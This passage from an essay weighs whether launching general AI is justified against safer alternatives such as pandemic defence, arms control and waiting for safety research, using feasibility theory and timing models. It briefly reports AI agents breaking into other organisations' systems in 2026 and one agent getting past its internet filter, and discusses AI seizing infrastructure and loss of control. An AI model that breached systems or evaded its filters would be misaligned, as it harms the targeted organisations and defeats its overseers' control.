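Alignment research might even increase the danger by making AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method. It made ChatGPT much more polite, which contributed to its success and helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen compares people who focus only on alignment to a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics by strengthening weak arms. Stronger arms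 would help at first, but training like a weightlifter would eventually make the swimmer slower.

Nielsen would rather people worked on safety that companies have little commercial reason to provide, such as better institutions, defensive technology, and ways to pause or slow AI development. Fire protection gives an idea of the possible cost. He cites estimates that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion protecting itself against fire and lost another $55 billion to it. Much of that protection is in building materials and fire codes, because matches can't be designed to light only safe fires.

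His argument has at least two weak points. An AI might seize control of ordinary robots and infrastructure without inventing any new weapon, in which case alignment would directly address the main danger. An aligned system might also refuse to develop technologies that institutions couldn't handle. Nielsen doesn't say that alignment is useless. In a postscript, he considers AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's objection that if a single superintelligence ends up in charge of everything, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replies that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that companies will generally fund it anyway because customers want AI that behaves well.

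The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 suggest that commercial incentives have not yet produced enough control. They don't refute his larger point, since perfectly obedient agents could carry out the same attacks for a criminal.

If Nielsen is right about the spread of destructive power, Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first works only if the first system is aligned and society can also cope with the systems and discoveries that follow. Building defences and better institutions beforehand would make society more likely to cope. Nielsen admits that he has no complete plan for building them, and that defensive work will increasingly rely on AI, which could strengthen the companies whose power worries him.

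### Telling protective from dangerous technology

Differential technological development works only if people can tell which technologies to speed up. Nielsen's 2024 notes give several cases in which informed people disagree. Missiles that survive a first attack can threaten cities, but they can also deter war. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or give a company influence over its users' thoughts. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, but Bostrom's list of dangers includes forms of it that individuals could use alone. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who vaccinates only his own side and then releases the disease.

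Restricting a tool's abilities may not be enough to make it safe. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a biological AI model called Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes. For safety, it left out viruses that infect people, other animals or plants, and the model was then very poor at generating human viruses. But *Which Future?* points out that anyone could probably restore that ability with further training, because Arc released the model openly. Companies also have a legitimate reason to restore it, since some gene therapies use modified viruses that have to enter human cells and avoid the immune system.

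Other technologies are much more clearly protective. Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as protective, and air filters and sewage testing for disease seem to belong with them. They would be of little use to an attacker, and people can stop using them if they cause problems. A critic of general AI has a stronger case when proposing alternatives like these than when proposing a missile shield.

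The same doubt applies to superintelligence, which Bostrom classed as protective in 2002. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, and wonders how much these judgements depend on whichever danger is getting the most attention. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. Nielsen recommends that independent people with varied backgrounds assess each technology and regularly reassess it. They would have to start early, because by the time a technology's effects are obvious, companies and governments may depend on it too much to change course.

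## Whether politically difficult alternatives count as available

Most of the alternatives to general AI need governments to act, and governments often don't. They could have paid for sewage sequencing years ago, and the United States and Russia could have kept a legal limit on their warheads. So a defender of general AI can admit that vaccines and treaties would be safer but say they aren't real options because politicians won't adopt them. Lazar defines necessity by comparing an act only with available options, so this objection could rule out most of the alternatives, depending on what makes an option available.

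### What can't happen, what probably won't, and what people refuse to do

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith 2012) starts from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could actually bring it about. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) turns this idea into two questions.

The first question is whether any person or organised group can do something that has some chance of producing the outcome in the time available. If nobody can, the outcome is infeasible, as with dismantling 12,000 nuclear warheads by tomorrow morning. Lawford-Smith calls facts that rule out an outcome "hard constraints". They include the laws of nature, but also limits that may change later, such as the most money a builder could raise this year.

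The second question is how feasible the outcome is. She measures this by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes its best action, which she writes as P(*O* | max *A*). Institutions, the economy, culture and other people's motives can lower this probability without reducing it to zero. A treaty banning a profitable technology faces such obstacles.

The agent's own reluctance doesn't lower the probability, because the probability is calculated on the assumption that the agent has chosen the action. Otherwise people could escape a duty by not wanting to do it. Difficulty doesn't lower the probability either. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, though it would take all his time and money. Putting all his money on black at a casino would be easy, but he would have slightly less than an even chance of doubling it.

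An option that nobody can carry out does not count as available under the necessity test. If an option might fail because of other people, the developer should discount its benefits by the chance of failure. If the only obstacle is that the developer doesn't want to do it, the developer should count its benefits in full.

Attempting a politically difficult alternative can leave less expected risk than launching general AI, even if the attempt will probably fail. In the worked comparison, existential risk is 6 percentage points if nothing is done, 5.6 with general AI and 3.2 with the effective narrow measures. Suppose an attempt to get the narrow measures adopted succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing. The expected risk is then 6 − 2.8*p*, which is lower than 5.6 if *p* is above about 14 per cent. If the developer could still launch its AI after a failed attempt, an even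 smaller chance of success might be enough, because failure would only delay the launch.

The probability that a politically difficult alternative will be adopted should be estimated on the assumption that somebody tries to get it adopted. For example, the nuclear experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought governments would be more likely to adopt a secure crisis network if a non-profit had $500 million to promote it. A foundation with that much to spend should use the higher estimate.

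*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that this kind of definition ignores whatever stops people from trying. For example, a chief executive might never try to halt a project because the shareholders would dismiss anyone who did. The shareholders' opposition is a real obstacle for the chief executive. But they own the company, so their opposition is part of the company's own unwillingness when the question is what the company could do.

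### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's future failings affect what it ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the dispute with a student who asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't review it, the student will get no job. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agrees to, she won't.

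Actualists say she should decline because she wouldn't actually do the review, while possibilists say she should agree because she could. A government that would neglect its pandemic defences if it held back general AI faces the same kind of choice, shown here with the figures from the worked comparison.

| What the government does | Total risk, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Holds back general AI and builds the narrow defences | 3.2 |
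| Launches general AI | 5.6 |
| Holds back general AI and then neglects the defences | 6 |

An actualist would tell this government to launch, and a possibilist would tell it to hold back and build the defences.

Both views have awkward results. Under possibilism, the professor should take a step that will lead to the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is. Under actualism, people's own vices can excuse them. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but an actualist has to say that he should kill the one.

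Possibilism seems the better guide to whether someone may put others at risk. The government in the table would be telling people that it has to endanger them because it would otherwise fail to protect them, even though it could protect them. Hurka similarly denied that a nation can justify a destructive war by saying it would otherwise start a worse one.

Actualists are right that people should plan for their own weaknesses, and a second-best duty is one way to allow for this. In a case from the encyclopedia, Ben has three buttons that would kill one, two and three people respectively. He ought to press none of them. If he is going to press one anyway, he ought to press the one that kills one person, but that doesn't justify the death. Similarly, if a government really will neglect its defences, launching general AI might be the less bad of its two failures. Even that depends on weighting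 imposed and averted risk equally, since the gain is only 0.4 points.

A third group, the securitists, consider what the agent could ensure now. On their view, the professor should agree if she could form an intention today that would carry her through to finishing the review. Governments have more ways to bind themselves than professors do. They can sign ten-year contracts for respirators, or pass a law that forbids a launch until the sewage network is running. A government that could bind itself in such ways can't treat its future neglect as a fixed fact, even if it rejects possibilism.

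### A company, a government and several governments

What counts as an obstacle depends on who is choosing. Lawford-Smith illustrates this with a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One picker can't save them all, but a fruit-pickers' union can. She doesn't count a loose crowd as an agent, even if it contains enough pickers, because it has no way to make decisions.

Humanity is more like a crowd than a union because it has no procedure for deciding whether to build general AI. So "humanity could stop" doesn't describe an option that anyone has. But a few governments could set up such a procedure, and they could begin without everyone's agreement.

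| Alternative | One AI company | One government | Several governments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not launching general AI of its own | Can decide alone | Can decide alone, and can stop companies under its laws | Can all agree to refrain |
| Cleaner air and sewage testing | Can pay for some | Can build a national system | Can share samples and warnings |
| Limits on nuclear weapons | Can only lobby | Can make offers and cut its own weapons | Can sign and monitor a treaty |
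| Stopping every general AI project | Can only influence rivals | Can stop projects at home and negotiate abroad | Can set joint limits and press other countries to follow |

A company can't revive arms control, but the American government can do its own part in the negotiations. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, makes a similar point about American healthcare. A group of volunteers with day jobs may have little chance of reforming it, but Congress and the president could do so by passing a law. Some might lose office as a result, but Silva treats that as a personal loss, not as evidence that they can't pass the law.

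When a government decides whether to license a company to launch general AI, it should compare the options that the government has. If the government could buy air filters for the whole country, the company's inability to buy them is no reason to give it a licence.

The alternatives also have to be affordable together. Silva discusses the philosopher David Wiens's objection that two goals may each be achievable without there being enough money for both. In this case there probably is enough. At Esvelt's price of under $300 each, respirators for the most essential tenth of Americans would cost about $10 billion, less than a twentieth of what the United States spent on fire protection in 2014. Grimm's sewage and airport network would cost up to another $100 million a year.

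### Whether others will build it anyway

An AI company can't control its rivals, so it may treat their plans as part of the situation it faces. Those plans are a better excuse for rejecting a less risky alternative than the company's own reluctance is. If a reckless rival is about to launch general AI, the company may say that holding back wouldn't prevent the launch.

But the rival's launch doesn't by itself make the company's launch safer. Suppose the rival's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the company's has a 4 per cent chance. If the company's launch would stop the rival's, the risk falls from 5 to 4 per cent. If both launch and the risks are independent, it rises to about 8.8 per cent. The company needs evidence that its system would displace the rival's or make it less dangerous.

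The argument also reduces the benefit the company can claim. If others will build general AI anyway, the world will get its protection against pandemics and nuclear war without the company. The company can claim credit only for the difference its own system makes, perhaps by being safer or arriving sooner. Several developers may each believe they are the most careful, and most of them must be wrong.

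The excuse is even weaker for the developers as a group. If each builds only because the others will, all of them could stop together. They are like Lazar's three defenders, who could cooperate to subdue their attackers without killing anyone. The developers would still need a way to agree to stop and to check that nobody was cheating.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the same reasoning as it applies to countries. They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

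On those scores, racing is the better choice for each country if the other's decision is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can influence whether its rival races, through deterrence, offers of cooperation and its own behaviour. They use the scores only to rank the outcomes, but if the numbers are taken literally and China is certain to race if the United States does, the United States scores 2 by racing. If it holds back and China races with probability *q*, its expected score is 3(1 − *q*), so holding back is better if it lowers the probability that China races to below one in three.

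The scores may also be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would increase catastrophic risks to the winner as well as the loser, including the risk that a rival starts a war to avoid being dominated. If two reckless projects are more dangerous to a country than one, racing might not be its best response even if its rival is certain to race.

They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, though they find such certainty implausible. A small company has less reason than the United States or a leading developer to expect that its restraint will change anything. But if it falls behind, it also does less to make anyone safer by building, so its case for adding another dangerous system isn't clearly better than theirs.

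### Necessity that comes from neglect

Sometimes an alternative is unavailable because the people now rejecting it neglected it earlier. Smith (2024), in *Cause for coercion*, asks whether a government may use force in an epidemic that it allowed to spread. He starts from Richard Coker's history of tuberculosis in New York. To save money, the city disregarded expert advice. It failed to act on rising infections until 1992, when it turned to detention and supervised treatment.

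Smith thinks such neglect is objectionable but need not rule out coercion. He imagines a hospital that failed to improve its ventilation, screen people at the door or run a vaccination programme. Late in an epidemic, banning visitors may be the only measure that would work in time. If the hospital's past failures made the ban impermissible, patients would suffer for mistakes they didn't make. A government that caused the danger may even have a stronger duty to protect people from it, but it should still have to answer for both the neglect and the coercion.

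The main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Schwartz, who argues that necessity depends partly on a person's earlier choices. If someone deliberately destroys her own escape route and then has to kill an attacker to survive, she breaches the necessity condition because she gave up a less harmful option. But Schwartz doesn't conclude that she must let herself be killed, and he would not blame her for killing the attacker. In a footnote, Smith adds another possible defence from Schwartz, that a harm which breaches necessity can still be permissible as a lesser evil.

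Someone could use Smith's argument to defend building general AI. They could argue that governments underfunded pandemic defence and let New START expire, but that the public shouldn't have to die in a pandemic or a nuclear war because of those failures. On this view, developers should build general AI even if wiser governments would have made it unnecessary.

This works only if the alternatives are no longer available, and most still are. Smith's hospital no longer has time to replace its ventilation, but American health officials could sequence the samples they already collect if they had the money, and the United States and Russia can still negotiate limits on their warheads. In Schwartz's terms, the defender has an escape route and is refusing to use it.

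If a virus were already killing most of the people it infected and only a general AI could find a treatment in time, past underfunding would be a poor reason not to use the AI. But the emergency would justify, at most, that particular use, not launching the AI years beforehand in case an emergency happened.

Smith's reason for allowing coercion also applies poorly to general AI. He wants to spare the public the consequences of official failure, but launching general AI would expose the same public to a new risk of extinction. People who went without respirators because of a budget cut would also bear the risk from the AI meant to make up for that cut.

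It matters who was responsible for the neglect. Smith doubts that a national health authority should lose its powers because regional authorities failed, and AI companies weren't the ones who let New START expire. A company is therefore less to blame than a government for the missing defences, though a company that had campaigned against paying for them would lose that excuse.

Smith adds that people who oppose coercion should be the strongest supporters of acting early, since early action makes coercion unnecessary. Both sides of the argument about AI have a similar reason to support pandemic defence, because it makes the critics' alternative a real option and protects the people whom developers say they want to protect. A developer who cites the danger of pandemics but opposes cheap defences against them is therefore hard to believe.

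### What happened when people tried to slow AI in 2026

In 2026, leading companies showed that they could pause some training temporarily, which bears on some claims about what is politically possible. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August and paused training of its top models in September. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The companies did this while competing with one another, so competition doesn't make all restraint impossible. But a six-week delay is weak evidence that a company would wait for years.

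Competition also weakened restraint at Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it. This is a small example of the influence that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, though letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice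 than giving up a model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

The American government did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

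On Lawford-Smith's account, Trump's refusal counts as a serious obstacle for anyone else trying to get a national limit on AI. But it doesn't make a limit unavailable to Trump, who could propose one and press Congress to pass it. So he can't defend the risk from American AI by saying that the American president won't slow it down.

Progress between countries was also slight. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. They also set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help them manage an accident, but neither it nor the Shenzhen declaration limits what either country builds.

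Ord argued in July that the United States and China could still eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks sceptics assume that the danger will always seem as abstract as it does now. As systems become more capable, leaders may see a threat to their own families and countries, and they could then agree out of self-preservation, even though arguments about existential risk have not persuaded them. He also thinks racing to dominate China would be a poor strategy, because it would invite an attack.

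The usual objection is that neither country could check whether the other was cheating. Ord answers that the Cold War superpowers sawed nuclear bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them, to prove the bombers were out of use. For AI, he suggests inspections, chips that report their location, and matched destruction of chips. He complains that many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

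Inspectors can count bombers more easily than computer programs, and a copied model could run somewhere they never visit. Verification looks more promising for training the largest models, because that needs big data centres. Similarly visible facilities made some of the bans in Sandberg's history work better.

Ord's other example is human cloning. Most scientists don't want to clone people because they think it would be wrong, which shows that a shared moral view can restrain researchers without inspectors watching every laboratory. AI is a harder case because companies expect to earn a great deal from it, while few people stood to get rich from cloning. Ord also acknowledges that a ban could backfire, because companies might gather more and more computing power just below the limit and race ahead when the ban ended.

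The events of 2026 give his prediction about visible danger mixed support. Leading companies became more willing to slow down and accept scrutiny after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the American government responded to the same incidents with a voluntary agreement. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a treaty on this evidence. But an agreement that began with only the two leading countries would greatly weaken the argument that "others will build it anyway", since each country gives the other as its reason.

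### The politics that AI's benefits depend on

Carrying out a general AI's proposals would require political cooperation, just as the alternatives would. Regulators would have to approve its vaccines, nuclear states would have to sign its treaties, and a government that won't pay to sequence sewage for pathogens may not pay for what the AI recommends either. Defenders of general AI sometimes assume this cooperation while discounting the alternatives as politically difficult.

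General AI imposes its risk whether or not governments cooperate. The next table uses the figures from the worked comparison. It assumes that neither the narrow measures nor general AI reduces other risks unless governments cooperate, and that the narrow measures add their small risk only if governments adopt them.

| Chance that governments cooperate | Expected risk with narrow measures | Expected risk with general AI |
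|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 10.5 |

If cooperation is unlikely, the narrow measures do little good and general AI makes things much worse than doing nothing. With these figures, general AI is better than doing nothing only if the chance of cooperation is above about 93 per cent.

The table's comparison is unfair to general AI if some of the benefits of general AI need little cooperation. Such an AI might make a vaccine so cheap that even a reluctant government would buy it, or suggest a compromise that both sides of a dispute preferred to their current position. An AI that only gave advice could do much of this too. A system that could act without governments' consent would avoid the political problem, but only by having power over everyone.

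Some of the alternatives need little international cooperation. A hospital can clean its air without waiting for a treaty, and a single country can test its sewage and store respirators for its workers. A defender of general AI who dismisses the alternatives as politically unrealistic has to explain why governments that wouldn't take even these steps would do what the AI's larger plans required.

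## Whether general AI is needed now or could come later

A company can wait before it launches general AI, even if it can't sign a treaty or test a whole country's sewage for disease. Waiting is a less risky alternative if safety research makes the AI less dangerous in the meantime. But pandemics and nuclear war remain possible during the wait, so a long enough delay could be more dangerous than an early launch.

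### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model balances these two effects. Let *h* be the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, and let *p* be the risk that launching the AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Humanity has a chance of e^(−*ht*) of surviving *t* years of waiting, and then a chance of 1 − *p* of surviving the launch. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*)

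Suppose safety research lowers *p* by a proportion *s* each year. Another year of waiting then cuts the AI's risk by about *sp*, which raises the chance of a safe launch by a proportion *sp*/(1 − *p*). The same year lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion *h*. People should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the loss, and launch when

*sp*/(1 − *p*) = *h*

This happens once *p* has fallen to *h*/(*s* + *h*).

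Suppose *p* starts at 10 per cent, *s* is 10 per cent a year and *h* is 0.1 per cent a year. The best time to launch is after 23 years, when the AI's risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 97 per cent, compared with 90 per cent with an immediate launch. If *h* is 1 per cent a year, the best time is after about one year, when the AI's risk is 9 per cent. Waiting that year raises the chance of surviving by only about 0.05 percentage points.

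A yearly risk of 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over a century, far more than any of the published estimates. Averaged over time, the non-AI risk is below 0.1 per cent a year in the estimates from Ord, the experts and the superforecasters. The rule gives waits of 25 to 31 years when it uses each source's own figure for AI's risk if someone builds it, and the same rate of safety progress. The waits are similar because they depend mainly on the ratio of AI's risk to the other risks.

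In the 23-year example, launching immediately fails the necessity condition because it imposes about 9 percentage points more risk than waiting and spares people only 2.3 points of other risk. A strict lesser-evil standard might count imposed risk five times as heavily as other risk, which would lengthen the best wait to about 39 years. Under that standard, even a yearly background risk of 1 per cent would justify a wait of 17 years.

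The next table shows how the best wait changes with the speed of safety progress, again with an initial AI risk of 10 per cent.

| Yearly fall in AI's risk | Best wait if other dangers add 0.1% a year | Best wait if other dangers add 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | None |
| 3% | 38 years | None |
| 10% | 23 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 11 years | 4 years |

If progress is fast, people don't need to wait long. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The longest waits come in between.

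The model assumes for simplicity that the AI's risk keeps falling for as long as people wait, that developers can build the system whenever they choose, and that a successful launch ends all other risk. If the AI would remove only half of that other risk, the rule should use half of *h*, and the best wait rises from 23 years to 30. Vaccines and arms control that halved the other dangers would have the same effect, so these alternatives to AI also make it safer to postpone AI. But if half-finished AI systems doubled the other dangers by helping attackers, the best wait would fall to 16 years.

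The right value of *h* also depends on whose survival counts. Binder notes that a government threatened by nuclear war may care more about its own survival than humanity's, and so accept a more dangerous launch. If it used 1 per cent for *h*, it would launch at an AI risk of 9 per cent, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1 per cent. Binder worries that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch. In the model, though, the government would have launched a little later anyway, at about the same AI risk, so the main loss would be the extra time in which others might have changed its mind.

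### Nuclear war and new technologies as reasons to hurry

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk from AI separately with state risks and with other step risks. It starts from a guess that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

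On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and other state risks add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. A year's delay would therefore remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added. A thousand-year delay would add only about 3 percentage points of state risk.

McAleese thinks other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates of the risk from these, including technologies nobody has foreseen, add up to about 8 per cent over the century. That averages less than 0.1 percentage points a year, a tenth of the risk that delaying AI would remove. But the danger may not be spread evenly. If a technology that could end civilisation were due next year, postponing a protective AI until the year after could add several points of risk at once. McAleese would rather slow that technology too than rush AI to get ahead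 of it, but doesn't think delays of hundreds of years would be wise.

The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that the risk falls by one point a year. A reader objected that cutting it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would probably take much longer than cutting it from 50 to 49. That seems right, but it doesn't support an early launch. The risk might instead fall each year by 2 per cent of its current level, which would also remove about one point in the first year. With Ord's figure for the other dangers, the best wait under Binder's rule would then be about 120 years, after which AI would still carry a 4 per cent risk.

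### Why Bostrom recommends a shorter wait

Bostrom gets much shorter waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because he counts the life-years of people alive today. His 97 per cent limit is the highest *p* for which (1 − *p*) × 1,400 exceeds the 40 years people have left, so it compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom lets the date vary, his result resembles Binder's rule, with ordinary mortality in place of existential risk. A person with an average of 40 years left has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, mostly from disease and ageing. That is 25 times the 0.1 per cent background risk in the earlier example, so there is much less reason to wait. If safety research cuts AI's risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

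The table compares Bostrom's waits at that rate of progress with the waits that would minimise existential risk if other dangers added 0.1 per cent a year.

| AI's risk today | Best wait for the life expectancy of people alive today | Best wait for minimising existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 95% | 16 years | 44 years |

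Even for people who care only about their own lifespans, the best time to launch general AI can depend on how they value future years. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately is best if AI's risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year. If people also discount the future by 3 per cent a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, launching immediately is again best.

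Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AI's risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The risk would almost halve in the first 1.3 years. If it started at 20 per cent, the best pause would also last 1.3 years.

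Building the system sooner can be better because safety progress is fastest once the system exists. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best plan from the same starting risk is to launch 3.7 years earlier, even after allowing for a pause.

At the same rates of progress, someone trying to minimise existential risk would pause for much longer, about 33 years if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. After a 1.3-year pause, an AI that started with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe would still have about a 10 per cent chance. The case for a brief pause therefore rests mostly on the deaths that superintelligence might prevent by curing ageing and disease, rather than on the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

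Bostrom has postponed his analysis of existential risk and warns that it "might never get done". He also notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity's future if they lowered existential risk. His 2026 models therefore don't establish premise 5, that waiting would not do better, when the aim is to reduce existential risk.

The deaths during a delay still matter. At the death rate Bostrom gives, about 1.4 billion people would die during a 23-year wait, and a superintelligence that cured ageing might have saved many of them. Someone who favours waiting has to accept those deaths, or hope that ordinary medicine and specialised AI can prevent some of them.

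But people needn't give the future much weight to prefer waiting longer than would maximise their own life expectancy. A reader of the paper tested what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If AI's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they would launch in about 22 years instead of about 9, and the risk at launch would be 16 per cent instead of 32.

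### What a surgeon would have to ask

Bostrom's surgery comparison is somewhat persuasive for individuals, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. But humanity as a whole isn't like a patient with a fatal illness. It can outlive all its present members, and according to published estimates it will very probably survive the next few decades without superintelligence.

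Before recommending a dangerous operation, a good surgeon would ask whether a safer treatment exists, whether it would be better to wait, and whether the patient consents. Bostrom examines the timing in detail and mentions that a more skilful surgeon might become available.

Bostrom gives safer treatments less attention. He considers a world in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for AI would then add less to their risk of death than waiting ten years would today. But he treats this as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. When readers raised the omission, he agreed that progress in cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, would also justify a later launch. But he said that few people choose cryonics and that progress on longevity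 had been slow. That may be true, but before agreeing to surgery, a patient would still want to know the chance that a safer treatment will arrive.

The mathematician Häggström's main concern in *Full speed ahead!*, a response to the paper, is consent. He thinks most people wouldn't accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Imposing the gamble on them, on the ground that it serves their real interests, would be a kind of paternalism. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but he doesn't ask for everyone's consent because that would amount to a ban.

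A majority vote is still weaker than a patient's consent, since a hospital can't operate on an adult who hasn't consented just because most other people agree. Someone with a terminal illness could object that they never consented to the delay. But they would be asking everyone else to accept a risk of death for their benefit, just as a patient who needs a transplant has no right to a healthy person's organs. Häggström's majority requirement seems a reasonable minimum, though it doesn't settle what a developer owes to the people who vote no.

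Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want for anyone else. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, arguing that a grandparent's wish for a later launch, for a grandchild's sake, may roughly balance the grandchild's wish for an earlier one. But this leaves out people who care about generations not yet born. Häggström calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as the result of looking at the problem from only one perspective.

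Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a plausible moral view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His method is a legitimate way to do philosophy, and he did say what he was leaving out. But other people can't use the result to defend a launch without accounting for what he omitted, including future generations and consent.

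Another critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simplest model would then give the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live much longer. The critic found the second option horrifying, but argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

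Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what level of risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more considerations. He also suggested that killing randomly chosen people might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. People who care about equality could object to such a lottery because it would leave some people dead and others with very long lives.

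The critic answered that launching can still be the better choice under the later models even when the risk is high, such as 32 per cent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is more useful to a government that fails to stop a launch than to the company that carries it out. Because the company would be imposing the risk itself, it couldn't defend a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone just by showing that average lifespans would rise.

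### Whether more time would make AI safer

All these waiting times depend on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer.

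The main scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan allows a delay of up to a year, about the time a rival would need to catch up if the leading lab stopped. The leading lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original speed. It can catch up on safety without slowing development later because its computing power quadruples in a year. After the year, an eighth of its computing power can do the capability research that would have taken half before.

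Under this plan the risk of losing control falls to 8 per cent if safety research is at least about 70 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive, no plan can both finish on time and keep the monthly risk below the scenario's limit of roughly 1 per cent. These results show that a year might matter a great deal, but they are based on forecasters' judgements. A risk of 8 per cent would still exceed most of the limits implied by the published estimates of other risks.

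How a lab uses the delay matters as much as its length. Under one proposed pause, labs would stop improving AI and use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, such a pause produces no safety knowledge, while the existing systems remain dangerous for longer. Slowing down without doing more safety research has a similar fault, because each new step is just as dangerous and people are exposed to the existing systems for months longer.

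Deciding whether to wait one more year requires less knowledge than choosing the best date. In the example with an AI risk of 10 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI's risk to 9.9 per cent. Safety research could achieve that even if it were a tenth as productive as the example assumes. If the background risk were 1 per cent, waiting a year would have to lower the AI's risk to about 9.1 per cent, which is harder to count on.

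The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI safety has a lot of room to improve, but not how fast it would improve. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers were far from able to certify finished systems as safe. In September 2026, the month after OpenAI held back its largest training run to study its safeguards, one of the company's agents got past its internet filter. A few weeks of extra work had clearly not solved the problem, but that is little evidence of what several years could do. Gan reports that Amodei expects slower capability gains to give safety work an extra year or two, and thinks current models make such work much more productive than it was a few years ago. That is a reason to expect some benefit from waiting, though Amodei hasn't measured it.

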